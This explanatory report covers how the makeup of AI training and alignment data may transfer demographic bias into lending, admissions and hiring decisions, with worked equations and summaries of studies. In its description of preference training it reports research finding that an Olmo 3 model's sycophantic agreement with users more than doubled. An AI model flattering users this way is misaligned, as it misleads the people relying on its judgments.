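# How the representation of demographic groups in AI training data can affect lending, admissions and other high-stakes decisions

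## What transfer of bias means and where it could enter

Suppose a bank gives a loan application to a language model, a program that has learned to write by predicting text, and asks it to approve or decline the loan. The application lists the applicant's income, debts and repayment record, and her covering letter mentions that she uses a wheelchair. The model declines it but approves an identical application that doesn't mention the wheelchair. The bank never trained the model on its loans, so its past refusals can't explain the difference. The cause could be training text about other subjects, such as conversations that taught the model how to talk about race and sex but contained less about disability.

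Transfer of bias means that the representation of a group in training data has a causal effect on decisions in a setting that the data did not cover. Representation here means how often the group appears, what the text says about it and who supplied the judgments. The US Department of Justice's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection* (2024), issued with other federal agencies, listed unrepresentative or imbalanced datasets among the possible sources of discrimination by automated systems. The cause is much harder to establish with transfer than with a credit model that learns from a bank's old refusals and repeats them, because in transfer the data and the decision have different subjects.

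Bias can transfer between tasks because a language model uses the same parameters, billions of numbers adjusted during training, to answer a chemistry question and to assess a credit file. Adjusting them for one purpose can change the model's answers elsewhere, though it need not. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, found larger demographic effects in aligned models than in their unaligned versions and suggest that the pattern "may extend beyond hiring".

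### The stages of training

Most developers keep their training data private. The Allen Institute for AI published all the training data for Olmo 3, a family of models with 7 or 32 billion parameters. The paper *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes each step in building the models.

Training starts with text prediction. The model receives a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Training then adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the token that came next. Olmo 3 trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, scientific papers and other documents, then on another 100 billion weighted towards mathematics, code and question answering, and then on 50 or 100 billion more to prepare it for long documents.

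The suppliers at this stage are the people who wrote the text, most of whom didn't know how it would later be used. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that a large web crawl is not a random sample of the internet, let alone of people. It leans heavily towards English, and an active minority of users writes most of what is on the web. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) argues that training data about AI can cause what its subtitle calls "self-fulfilling (mis)alignment". This effect has the same general form as transfer of bias, though it doesn't concern a demographic group.

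The product is a base model, which predicts text and has not yet had alignment training, though its training data can include similar material. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately put instruction examples and written-out reasoning into the 100-billion-token step, so a comparison of Olmo 3 before and after alignment training starts from a model that has already seen such material.

Alignment training, the later stages that teach a base model to follow instructions and human preferences, begins with example conversations. Each pairs a prompt with a good answer, which the model learns to reproduce. The version of Olmo 3 that reasons step by step was trained on about 2.3 million of them. People supplied many of the prompts, including those from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and OpenAssistant, a volunteer project. Other models wrote the answers. For chat and safety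 prompts, Ettinger and colleagues used DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model whose training data are not public. An imbalance in that data could reach Olmo 3 through the answers, and counting the groups named in the prompts would not reveal it.

Preference judgments come next. A judge marks the better of two answers to the same prompt. For the reasoning version of Olmo 3, the developers used no judge. For each of 200,000 prompts, they counted a 32-billion-parameter model's answer as better than that of a 0.6-billion-parameter model from the same family, and they trained Olmo 3 directly on the pairs.

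Pairs like these can teach a model things that nobody deliberately put in them. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) measured how often the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 sycophantically agrees with its user. The rate more than doubled after preference training and stayed high through the reinforcement learning that followed. Training only on pairs from a strong and a weak model produced a higher rate than training only on pairs judged by another model, GPT-4.1. The paper calls the data neutral, so data can change a behaviour that they are not about. Transfer of bias also requires that the change affect groups unevenly, which needs separate evidence.

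Many developers then train a reward model on the preference judgments. It gives any answer a score. In the usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a judge prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If two answers have equal scores, the predicted chance that an annotator prefers either one is 50%, and a one-point lead raises the chance for the higher-scoring answer to about 73%. Annotators judge a limited number of answers, but the reward model can score any answer, including answers about credit files that no annotator saw. It may apply what it learned from the annotators' treatment of one subject to another.

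In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, each answer receives a score, and training shifts the parameters towards the answers that scored well. The score can come from a reward model, but Olmo 3 uses other sources. Its reasoning version trained on about 105,000 prompts. A rule compares mathematical answers with the known result, tests run the code, and small programs check whether an answer followed its instructions. For general chat, which makes up about a fifth of the prompts, another language model gives each answer a score between 0 and 1. That language model could favour a group if its own training data was lopsided, though it is hard to see how an algebra check could. All these stages produce an aligned model, and the examples, judgments and safety material used in them are its alignment data.

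### Four kinds of imbalance

The simplest imbalance is in how often each group appears. Wang and colleagues counted mentions in the safety portion of the example conversations used to train the version of Olmo 3 that answers without written-out reasoning. Of 110,295 conversations, 5.8% mention gender, 5.1% race and 4.6% disability. These shares are similar, but larger gaps can arise earlier, when developers filter web text for quality. Ziems and colleagues describe filters trained on Wikipedia and similar pages that favour writing from wealthy, educated, urban areas. Other filters they describe discard minority dialects because a small model trained on standard prose assigns the wording a low probability.

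Groups with similar counts can still be discussed differently. When Wang and colleagues counted only conversations about how people perceive or treat a group, or how they should, they found 22% fewer about disability than about gender and 33% fewer than about race. For conversations that argue for the group's equal standing, the gaps were 34% and 40%. A language model sorted the conversations and agreed with human annotators on 98 to 99% of those the annotators checked, so the counts are probably sound. But they cover only the safety portion, about 5% of the example conversations. The other 95%, which includes everyday chat, could show a different pattern.

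Bias can also enter through labels. A label is the judgment attached to a piece of text, such as "toxic", "safe" or "better than the other answer", and it can be wrong more often for one group than for another. Ziems and colleagues cite toxicity classifiers with racial and linguistic bias, which misjudge some people's ordinary speech more often than others'. Suppose a dataset holds 1,000 harmless messages from each of two groups, and 50 of the first group's messages are wrongly labeled toxic, compared with 200 of the second's. A model trained on these labels learns something false about the second group even though both groups appear equally often.

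Finally, the annotators may be a narrow set of people. They can be careful and consistent and still share a view that others would dispute. Ziems and colleagues report that Peking University hired 28 annotators for its safety preference data. More than 13,000 volunteers contributed to OpenAssistant, but 89.1% of them identified as male and their median age was 26. Some projects try to recruit a broader pool, such as PRISM, an Oxford dataset with participants from 33 underrepresented countries. The effect of a skewed pool depends on which parts of its work the developer uses. The training data for the reasoning version of Olmo 3 includes about 6,800 OpenAssistant prompts, but the answers were newly generated by DeepSeek R1, so the volunteers had little influence on them beyond writing the questions. When a model does the judging, the relevant people are those who built it and wrote its instructions.

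The distinction affects which remedy will work. Adding text about disabled people would correct a shortage of mentions but would not fix bad labels, and it could make things worse if the new text were hostile.

### Measuring the gap

A decision gap is the difference in outcomes between applicants who differ in group but not in relevant qualifications. Say a model reads two sets of equally strong loan files and approves 45% of disabled applicants and 50% of the others. The gap is five percentage points. Researchers often prefer the log discrimination ratio, the logarithm of one group's selection rate divided by the other's:

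$$\ln\left(\frac{0.45}{0.50}\right) = \ln(0.9) \approx -0.105$$

Zero means no gap, and a negative value means the group in the numerator does worse. Swapping the groups changes only the sign. Small values approximate percentage differences, so −0.105 means approvals are about 10% less frequent for the numerator group.

The log ratio depends on which outcome one counts. If approval rates are 90% and 95%, the log ratio for approvals is −0.054. But refusals are twice as common in the first group, 10% against 5%, so their log ratio is 0.69. A lender that approves most applicants can therefore look nearly even-handed when one counts approvals and badly skewed when one counts refusals. What a given log ratio means also depends on the design of the test. Wang and colleagues had models pick one of two candidates, so the two chances must add up to 100%, and a value of −0.105 would mean 47.4% against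 52.6%.

A gap can arise in two ways that discrimination law distinguishes. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of their group, as when a model refuses an application that it would have approved without the word "wheelchair". Disparate impact means applying the same rule to everyone when that rule burdens one group more than others. For example, a model that marks down any applicant with a year out of work will disadvantage disabled people more if illness has interrupted their careers more often.

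The usual audit, a matched-applicant test, submits the same application several times and changes only the applicant's group. It is well suited to finding disparate treatment but can miss disparate impact entirely, because every copy shows the same year out of work and is marked down equally for it. A model that passes may still produce unequal outcomes among actual applicants.

### The chain from data to a person

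Someone could be denied a loan through transfer because of the wheelchair in the covering letter only if three things happen in sequence. First, uneven data must change the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes at each layer while processing a text. Second, that change must affect the model's decision tendency, here the probability it gives to "approve" as against "decline". This may not happen, because a model could easily encode disability differently and only write more politely about it. Third, the altered tendency must change the outcome for a person.

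A bias in the model's output often doesn't change the final decision. If the bank acts on whichever word the model rates more likely, an applicant whose probability of approval drops from 92% to 89% still gets the loan, while one whose probability drops from 52% to 49% does not. A loan officer who reads the file may overrule the model, or may rely on its recommendation and turn a slight tendency toward denial into a refusal.

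Most studies test only one link in the chain from training data to decisions. A matched-applicant test measures a model's decision tendency but not its source, and a count of groups in the training data doesn't measure anything the model computes. Results from separate studies are hard to combine because they concern different models, groups and tasks. For example, a shift in one model's activations is weak evidence about another model's loan approvals.

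### Where language models are in use

Language models are now common in finance, but they seldom make the final decision. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey run with the Financial Conduct Authority, received responses from 196 firms. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 86% of those firms use AI, and generative AI, which produces text or images, accounts for 56% of the systems they reported. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) put foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most generative AI tools, at 17% of uses. The categories differ, so the two figures do not give a growth rate, but they clearly indicate growth.

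Only 105 firms answered the detailed questions about AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence. Of these, 80% use agents to support decisions. At most 9% use agents, or plan to within a year, for sensitive steps such as executing trades, initiating payments or approving customer outcomes. If transfer of bias affects British borrowers today, it probably does so mostly through the advice AI gives staff.

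*The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, found that 54% of surveyed financial firms worldwide were piloting or using AI in credit risk and underwriting, the assessment of whether to lend and on what terms. That figure covers AI of any kind, including older statistical methods, so it does not measure how many lenders let a language model judge applicants. The survey also found that 63% of firms run internal workflows built on outside foundation models. This bears more directly on transfer, because these firms inherit the effects of alignment data that they did not choose and usually cannot inspect.

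Ordinary statistical models still do much of the scoring. *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025) reports on workshops that European supervisors held with 13 banks already using AI for credit scoring or fraud detection. For credit scoring, these banks mainly used models based on decision trees, which sort applicants by a series of tests on figures such as income or debt. The supervisors warn that the sample is too small to represent the sector. In the United States, lenders build machine-learning underwriting models themselves or buy them from vendors, and FinRegLab (2026) notes that existing credit law applies to these models. A decision tree fitted to repayment records can be unfair, but it is not trained on text such as conversations about disability, so imbalances in a language model's training text cannot affect it directly. They could affect it indirectly if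 a language model summarised the applicant's documents or turned them into the figures that the tree used.

The use of AI in hiring is harder to measure. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance found that 34% of financial firms were piloting AI in human resources and workforce management, a category that covers much more than hiring. Among firms far along in their use of AI, 71% had at least a pilot in that area, compared with 36% of the rest. There appear to be no comparable figures for hiring across the wider economy or for university admissions, either on how many institutions use a language model to read applications or on how often its assessment decides the outcome.

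## Theory: how uneven data can change a decision

An imbalance in training data could affect a decision about a person through at least four mechanisms. A group may have too few examples for accurate estimates, or too few annotators to influence the reward model. The training text may associate the group with poor credit or low ability, or alignment training may teach norms of fair treatment without examples that apply them to that group. These mechanisms respond to different imbalances and sometimes have opposite effects. Most of the proofs concern simple statistical models, so they can show that an effect is possible and in which direction, but experiments are needed to measure its size in a language model.

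### Noisy estimates

Suppose a lender wants to know how often applicants with a strong profile, say ten years in one job and no missed payments, repay their loans. Across all applicants, 80% repay. If a group has few past borrowers, its own record is a poor guide, because a handful of defaults would change it a lot. Actuaries solved this problem long ago by blending the group's own record with the overall average. *In-Context Learning Enhanced Credibility Transformer* (2025) credits the method to Hans Bühlmann's work of 1967. In its simplest form the blend is

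$$\text{estimate} = \frac{n}{n+k} \times \text{own rate} + \frac{k}{n+k} \times \text{overall rate}$$

Here n is the number of examples from the group, and k is the variance of a single example's outcome divided by the variance of the true rates. Repayment is a yes-or-no outcome, so if the average repayment rate is 80%, a single outcome has a variance of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. If the true rates have a standard deviation of four percentage points around that average, their variance is 0.04² = 0.0016, and k is 0.16 / 0.0016 = 100.

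With 1,000 examples, the group's own record gets a weight of 0.91. With 50 examples it gets 0.33. Say that strong applicants from a large and a small group both repay 88% of the time, that weak applicants from both repay 72% of the time, and that the records happen to show exactly these rates:

| Profile | True repayment rate | Estimate from 1,000 examples | Estimate from 50 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
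| Strong | 88% | 87.3% | 82.7% |
| Weak | 72% | 72.7% | 77.3% |

Scarce data makes everyone in the small group look more average than they are. As a result, a lender that requires 85% refuses strong applicants from the small group while approving equally good ones from the large group. A lender that requires 75% approves weak applicants from the small group while refusing equally weak ones from the large group.

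The theory of statistical discrimination in economics uses the same arithmetic. Onuchic (2022), in *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination*, sets out Edmund Phelps's 1972 model, in which an employer sees a noisy test score and moves it towards the average of the worker's group, moving it further when that group's scores are noisier. If wages equal estimated productivity, two equally productive groups earn the same on average, because stronger workers' losses and weaker workers' gains cancel out. Dennis Aigner and Glen Cain pointed out in 1977 that these need not cancel when pay is not proportional to the estimate. A yes-or-no decision is an extreme case, since an applicant just below the cutoff gets nothing.

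Which group loses depends on how selective the decision is. *Fairness in Selection Problems with Strategic Candidates* (2022) cites a result that a decision-maker who corrects for noise selects too few people from the group with noisier data when fewer than half of all candidates are selected. If the distributions are symmetric, the effect reverses when more than half are selected. This would therefore harm a small group with noisier data at a selective university, and perhaps help it slightly at a lender that approves nine in ten applicants.

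The direction of the effect also changes if nobody corrects for the noise. *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (2020) models a decision-maker who takes the raw estimates at face value. A minority's estimates can be more scattered because they are based on fewer past cases, so more of its members score above a high cutoff by luck. Applicants' behaviour also matters. In *Pitfall of Precision in Noisy Signaling* (2026), the group with noisier signals has a lower approval rate, but the decision-maker would rather invite applications from it because its members behave less strategically.

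A language model doesn't compute this blend explicitly, and there is no obvious value of k for it. But it uses the same parameters for every group, so patterns from a common group plausibly fill in for a rare one. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, give a more general formula for a model's error on group g:

$$\text{error}_g \approx \sigma_g^2\, n_g^{-p} + \tau_g^2\, n^{-q} + \delta_g$$

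The first term shrinks as the dataset gains examples from the group, and the second shrinks as the whole dataset grows. The third is a minimum error that more data of the same kind can't reduce. A lender might reach this minimum if its records contain little information about some applicants, as with thin credit files. The formula captured the main trends in the experiments by Rolf and colleagues, but it describes only the size of the errors, not whom they favour.

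### Averaged preferences

The Bradley–Terry formula goes from a reward model's scores to predicted judgments, and training goes the other way. Let p be the share of judgments that favour answer A over answer B, and let d be the difference between their scores. Training minimises the loss

$$L(d) = -p \ln \sigma(d) - (1-p)\ln\big(1-\sigma(d)\big) $$

where σ(d) is the chance that the formula predicts. The slope of this loss is σ(d) − p, so the minimum lies where the predicted chance equals the observed share. Solving for d gives

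$$d = \ln\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)$$

Nothing in the loss records who made each judgment. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, show that when groups disagree, p is the average of their preferences weighted by their shares of the data. Imagine that 90% of annotators prefer A with probability 0.8 and the other 10% prefer B with probability 0.8. Then

$$p = 0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.74, \qquad d = \ln\left(\frac{0.74}{0.26}\right) \approx 1.05$$

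A reward model trained only on the majority would put A ahead by 1.39 points, and one trained only on the minority would put B ahead by the same amount. The pooled rate of 0.74 is 0.06 from the majority's rate and 0.54 from the minority's, nine times as far. Chakraborty and colleagues prove more generally that the mismatch between the reward model's parameters and a group's own preferences is at least proportional to one minus the group's share, multiplied by a measure of how distinctive its preferences are.

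Reinforcement learning can then turn a moderate lead into near-total dominance. In the standard setup, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain, the ideal result of training is

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y)\, e^{\beta r(y)}$$

where π_base(y) is the probability of an answer before this stage, r(y) is its reward, and β sets how hard training pushes towards high rewards. Say the model starts out writing A and B equally often. With β at 1, it ends up writing A 74% of the time, which matches the pooled judgments. With β at 5, it writes A 99.5% of the time. The minority supplied a tenth of the judgments, and 26% of all judgments favoured B, but the model now gives B about once in 190 answers.

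Recruiting enough minority annotators to triple their share to 30% lowers the pooled rate to 0.62, but with β at 5 the model still writes B only 8% of the time. In this example, the minority's preference prevails only when the minority makes up more than half of the annotators. Many developers make the problem worse by reducing several annotators' judgments of a pair to a majority vote before training, as Halpern and colleagues note. With three annotators drawn at random from the original pool, the vote goes to A 83% of the time, and the reward gap grows from 1.05 to 1.60.

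Pairwise judgments record which answer people prefer but not how much the choice matters to them. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) imagine a company that trains a college-admissions assistant on its customers' feedback. Most customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, US federal aid for low-income students. The assistant learns to mention the grant less, which slightly improves its answers for most users but leaves poorer students without information they need to judge whether they can afford college. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with many possible answers, a reward model trained on such judgments ranks them by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average chance of beating the others. Under that rule, an option that matters a great deal to a few people can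 lose to one that most people mildly prefer.

Some methods are designed to protect the minority. In MaxMin-RLHF (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback), Chakraborty and colleagues fit a separate reward model for each group and train the language model to raise the reward of whichever group is worst off. In their test of ordinary training, most simulated annotators wanted positive film reviews and a minority wanted short ones. The trained model wrote very positive reviews and ignored length.

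*SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2026) repeated the film-review experiment with MaxMin-RLHF and varied the minority's share. MaxMin-RLHF needed a minority share of about 20% before the two groups reached some form of parity. Scarce data is again the reason, because a reward model fitted only to the minority's judgments is unreliable when there are few of them. The main term in the bound on the model's error is proportional to one over the square root of the number of judgments, so cutting the minority's share of a fixed dataset from 20% to 1% makes that term about 4.5 times as large. A method can therefore give a small group full priority and still serve it badly, because its estimate of what the group wants is inaccurate.

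Their alternative, SharedRep-RLHF, learns features of good answers from everyone's judgments and uses each group's own data only to weight those features. On film reviews with a 1% minority, the minority's average score rose from 0.59 under MaxMin-RLHF to 0.69, compared with 0.81 for a model trained on the true preferences. On school mathematics problems with a 5% minority, it rose from 0.14 to 0.29. At minority shares of 15% and 20% on the same problems, however, SharedRep-RLHF did slightly worse than MaxMin-RLHF. Pooling judgments across groups is most useful when a group has too little data of its own. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* also separates the groups' preferences and, in a controlled setting, reports a gap of 9.6 percentage points between the best- and worst-served groups, down from 15.9. The groups in the film-review and mathematics experiments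 differ in artificial tastes, such as a liking for brevity. Real demographic groups probably disagree much less on most questions.

Whether averaging is a mistake depends on the annotators' role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes annotators who apply the designers' views to new cases, those who provide evidence about some fact, and those who have authority to decide because they represent the public. There is little reason to give a minority extra weight if annotators only apply the designers' views, but there may be good reason if they represent the public or provide evidence about its standards.

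Under this mechanism, a group's share of the annotators should matter only when the groups disagree about something that bears on the decision. If both groups in the example preferred A with probability 0.8, the pooled rate would be 0.8 whatever their sizes. Averaging human judgments also cannot explain a gap that arises in preference training without human judges, as with the reasoning version of Olmo 3.

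### Learned associations

Text prediction rewards a model for learning which words go together. Suppose the training text contains 10,000 sentences about members of one group, of which 2% mention missed payments, and 1,000 sentences about another group, of which 6% do. A model that predicts this text well will give words about missed payments three times the probability after a mention of the second group. If part of that association enters a credit decision, then the two groups' log odds of approval (the logarithm of the chance of approval divided by the chance of refusal) differ by

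$$-c \times \ln\left(\frac{0.06}{0.02}\right) \approx -1.10\,c$$

where c measures how far the decision draws on the association. If c is 0.1, an applicant with a 50% chance of approval drops to about 47%. If c is zero, the association exists in the model and has no effect on loans. The size of the group's presence in the text doesn't appear in the formula. Ten times as many sentences about the second group would leave the gap as it was if 6% of them still mentioned missed payments.

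Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, looked for such an association inside three small open models. They recorded the models' internal activations for statements by experts, such as one about years of study, and for statements by beginners, and subtracted the average of the second from the average of the first. The result is a direction e in the space of activations. For any text with activations h, the expertise score is

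$$E = \frac{h \cdot e}{\lVert e \rVert}$$

which measures how far the activations point in that direction. They then asked career questions and added a remark about who was asking. The score responded to things that ought to matter, such as whether the person worked in a relevant profession. It also shifted with things that ought not to. The smallest model, Gemma-2-2B, gave White and Black users higher scores than Hispanic and Asian users, whereas Gemma-2-9B gave high scores to Black, Hispanic and low-income users. These patterns don't match a single familiar stereotype, and they differ between two models from the same family.

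To test whether the score affects decisions, Fuentes and Mueller gave the models 111 résumés for an IT job and added or subtracted the expertise direction while the models processed them. Gemma-2-2B recommended hiring 49.6% of candidates without any change, 74.6% with the direction added and 24.8% with it subtracted. For Llama-3-8B, subtraction cut the rate from 95.3% to 41.2%. So demographic words can move the score, and moving the score can change hiring recommendations. But the researchers chose the size of the shift, and a word such as "Hispanic" may shift the score by much less. They also didn't trace the associations back to the training text, so the experiment doesn't show whether uneven data produced them.

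### Norms that cover only some groups

Alignment data include conversations that teach a model not to hold a person's race or sex against them. The model might learn a general principle from these and apply it to everyone, or it might learn a narrower lesson about only the groups named in the conversations. In the second case, the model can end up treating two groups very differently even if they started out equally disadvantaged.

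A small invented example shows how. Let g be a group's log discrimination ratio in the base model. Let alignment training multiply the model's sensitivity to everything in the application by s, and let it add a benefit a in proportion to v, the group's coverage in material about fair treatment:

$$g_{\text{after}} = s\,g_{\text{before}} + a\,v$$

With a starting value of −0.03, s = 2 and a = 0.10, a fully covered group ends up with an advantage of 0.04. A group with 60% coverage ends up at zero, and one with 20% coverage ends up at −0.04, a larger penalty than it started with.

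Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in hiring: advantages for women and Black candidates and a penalty for disabled candidates, all larger after alignment training. A strict norm of equal treatment would have moved every gap towards zero, so the models seem to have learned something closer to favouring groups that the text defends. But this explanation doesn't fully account for the disability penalty. Olmo 3's safety data had 60% as much material about equal standing for disability as for race. With the numbers chosen here, that would remove the advantage without producing a penalty. For a penalty to appear, coverage would have to matter more than these numbers assume, or something else would have to contribute.

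One possible explanation is that the norm of equal treatment fits disability badly. Wang and colleagues point out that equal treatment, the usual principle for race and sex, means ignoring a trait, while the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 requires reasonable accommodation, which means taking the trait into account. A model that had learned only to ignore a disability would still mark an applicant down for a year out of work that the disability caused. Studies of the Act's effect on disabled people's jobs and wages also have mixed results, partly because accommodation can make hiring look more expensive. Text that discusses disability rights at length could therefore teach a model to link disability with cost.

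If this mechanism is at work, examples that apply a fair-treatment norm to a neglected group should narrow that group's gap, but unrelated mentions of the group should not. Groups that alignment data seldom name, such as people with a particular accent or from a poor background, should also fare worse than groups the data often name. Fuentes and Mueller's career questions provide slight evidence of this. The difficulty of the models' answers hardly changed with the user's race or gender, but it did change with income, which may get less attention in alignment training. Other explanations are possible, since nobody counted what those models' alignment data contained.

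### Why balance is neither necessary nor sufficient

When estimates are noisy, their quality depends on the number of examples from a group rather than the group's share of the data, so developers need not give every group the same amount. If k is 100, a group with 10,000 examples gets a weight of 0.990 on its own record and a group with a million gets 0.9999, so the estimates are almost equally good even though one group is a hundred times larger. Developers also have no general reason to copy the population's proportions. Rolf and colleagues show that when an extra example is worth the same in every group, the mix that minimises average error gives minorities more than their population share. If a group's error is inversely proportional to its number of examples, a group that makes up 10% of the population should supply 25% of the data.

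Having little text about a group can even protect it from prejudice in that text. Suppose again that 6% of the text about a group mentions missed payments, against 2% of text overall, and that the difference reflects prejudice. With k at 100, the blended estimate is 3.3% with 50 examples and 5.6% with 1,000. More text of the same kind strengthens the false association, and more favourable text would likewise strengthen a favourable one. The number of mentions alone therefore doesn't show whether having few of them helps or harms the group.

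Equal numbers of examples from each group also don't guarantee equal treatment, because the content of those examples can still differ, as in Olmo 3's safety data. In *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) balanced a set of images so that each label appeared equally often with men and with women. Image-recognition models trained on the balanced set still exaggerated the links between labels and gender as much as models trained on unbalanced data, possibly because other features of the images still differed between men and women.

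Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024) derive a similar result mathematically in *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*. They compare the gap in error between two groups that share one model with the gap when each group has its own. In ridge regression, a linear method that penalises large weights, sharing a model can widen the gap even if the groups are equally large and no feature is misleadingly correlated with the outcome. A different penalty or a shorter training run can reduce the effect. The theory agrees with tests on synthetic data and on images of coloured digits, but Subramonian and colleagues acknowledge that some of these effects could differ in nonlinear networks, which include all language models.

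Biased past decisions can mislead a model no matter how many examples it has. *Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) considers a résumé-scoring system trained on the scores of a biased manager, who marks some good candidates from one group as bad. For example, the training data might contain 1,000 strong résumés from each of two groups, with 900 in each group coming from good candidates. If the manager marks 30% of the second group's good candidates as bad, 630 are still labeled good, and a model that accepts anyone more likely good than bad accepts strong résumés from both groups. If the manager marks half of them as bad, only 450 are labeled good, and the model rejects every strong résumé from the second group, even though both groups are equally represented in the data. *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* (2019) shows that reweighting the examples can recover the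 true labels, provided that the bias has the mathematical form the method assumes.

Past prejudice against a group can lead an algorithm to favour that group. In *Bias In, Bias Out?*, Rambachan and Roth (2019) study algorithms trained on outcomes that are recorded only for people who were approved, such as loan repayments. Suppose applicants from groups A and B have files that look identical. A loan officer can tell each applicant's true chance of repaying from an interview that isn't recorded in the data. In both groups, these chances are spread evenly between 60% and 100%. The officer is prejudiced against B, and lends to members of A whose chance is at least 70% but requires at least 90% from members of B. Among those who got loans, 85% of A and 95% of B repay. An algorithm trained on these repayments therefore rates B as the safer group and favours it.

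The reversal happens only if the officer has information that the algorithm lacks and the algorithm learns from repayment. If the bank instead trains the algorithm to predict the officer's decisions, then in the records the officer approved 75% of A and 25% of B, and the algorithm reproduces the prejudice.

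## Experiments that change training data or adapt a trained model

The most direct way to find out whether training data cause a bias is to edit the data, retrain the model and compare the two versions. If nothing else changes, any difference comes from the edit or from chance. Few researchers can afford this for a large model, so some repeat only a short stretch of training and others train very small models. Other researchers leave the original data alone and test whether a model's existing bias remains after they adapt the model to a task.

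### Editing the text and retraining

*Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) used the 1- and 7-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3. OLMo 2's developers published its training text in order, along with checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Researchers can therefore load a checkpoint and rerun the later training with changes.

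The experiment starts from WinoBias, a test of paired sentences about two people with different jobs. One example is "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design", and its partner has "he" instead of "she". The model must choose which person the pronoun refers to. Nadkarni and colleagues measured gender bias as the model's accuracy on sentences that fit a stereotype, such as a male pronoun for a mostly male job, minus its accuracy on sentences that go against it. From 783 pairs, they selected those in which the model got only the stereotyped sentence right.

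Next they searched a batch of the training text for documents that mentioned the stereotyped jobs, and changed the pronouns in them. For mostly male jobs they made every male pronoun female, and for mostly female jobs they did the reverse. The matching was crude, since a document counted even if the pronoun referred to somebody else. They then returned to the checkpoint before that batch and resumed training on the edited text, with the same settings and document order. They did this three times for each edit and also retrained on the original text for comparison.

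| Model | Stereotype targeted | Sentence pairs | Documents edited | Tokens edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | Male jobs | 82 | 12.1% | 0.6% |
| 1 billion | Female jobs | 91 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| 7 billion | Male jobs | 29 | 7.7% | 0.4% |
| 7 billion | Female jobs | 18 | 4.5% | 0.4% |

Gender bias fell in all four cases, and it fell more in the smaller model, which was more biased to begin with. Changing fewer than 1% of the tokens was enough to have an effect.

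The researchers needed to retrain on the original text as a control because they had picked sentence pairs on which the model made biased errors. Some of those errors were probably due to chance and would disappear in any rerun. Identical runs gave different results, which Nadkarni and colleagues attribute to how training is spread across processors. On three multiple-choice knowledge tests in the same paper, the standard deviation between identical runs ranged from 0.8 to 4.9 percentage points. The result for the larger model and female jobs is the least reliable of the four because it is based on only 18 sentence pairs, so one changed answer moves the bias score by 5.6 points.

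Swapping pronouns near job titles probably also leaves in place much of what teaches a model about gender and work. In a parallel experiment on facts such as the capital of France, Nadkarni and colleagues replaced the documents that mentioned both the subject and the answer. Accuracy on those facts fell but stayed 31 to 67 points above what the model would get by always giving the most common answer. The model stopped learning the facts completely only when they replaced every document that mentioned either one, which was 17 to 44% of the batch.

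All this happened very early in training. Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, tested hundreds of checkpoints and found that stereotype scores in the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 rose most sharply in the first 130,000 steps, about 7% of the total. Early training is therefore a sensible stage to study. But the edited stretch lasted 500 steps, about 0.03% of training, and its effect could fade over the remaining 1.9 million steps. Nadkarni and colleagues note, however, that their result agrees with a 2023 experiment by Stella Biderman and colleagues, who swapped pronouns late in the training of Pythia, another family of open models.

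A more basic limit is that the experiment tested how a model chooses whom a pronoun refers to, not how it makes decisions about a person's loan or job. It also doesn't show that the effect transfers to other subjects, because the edited text and the test are both about pronouns and job titles. It does show that the wording of training text can cause a gender bias in a model's answers.

### Training small models from scratch

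If a model is small enough, researchers can change all of its training text. In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) used a model trained on 100 million words, about as many as a child may have encountered by the age of 13. It resembles BERT, an older Google model that learns by filling in missing words, but one training run takes about 30 hours of processor time instead of more than 500. When the researchers applied existing bias-reduction methods to both models, the changes in bias and performance matched closely.

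Their bias score averages two tests, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs. Both measure how often a model assigns a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to its opposite, and a score of 50% means no overall preference.

Male words were twice as common as female words in the original text. For every sentence with a gendered word, Trhlik and colleagues added a copy with the gender flipped, a method known as counterfactual data augmentation. This made the collection 59% larger, and the model trained on it was clearly less biased. As a control, they added the same number of random duplicate sentences instead. Both additions hurt the model's grammar and general knowledge equally, but the duplicates reduced bias only slightly, so most of the reduction came from the flipped content. The results with flipped sentences were stable across four random seeds, the numbers that determine a training run's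 random choices.

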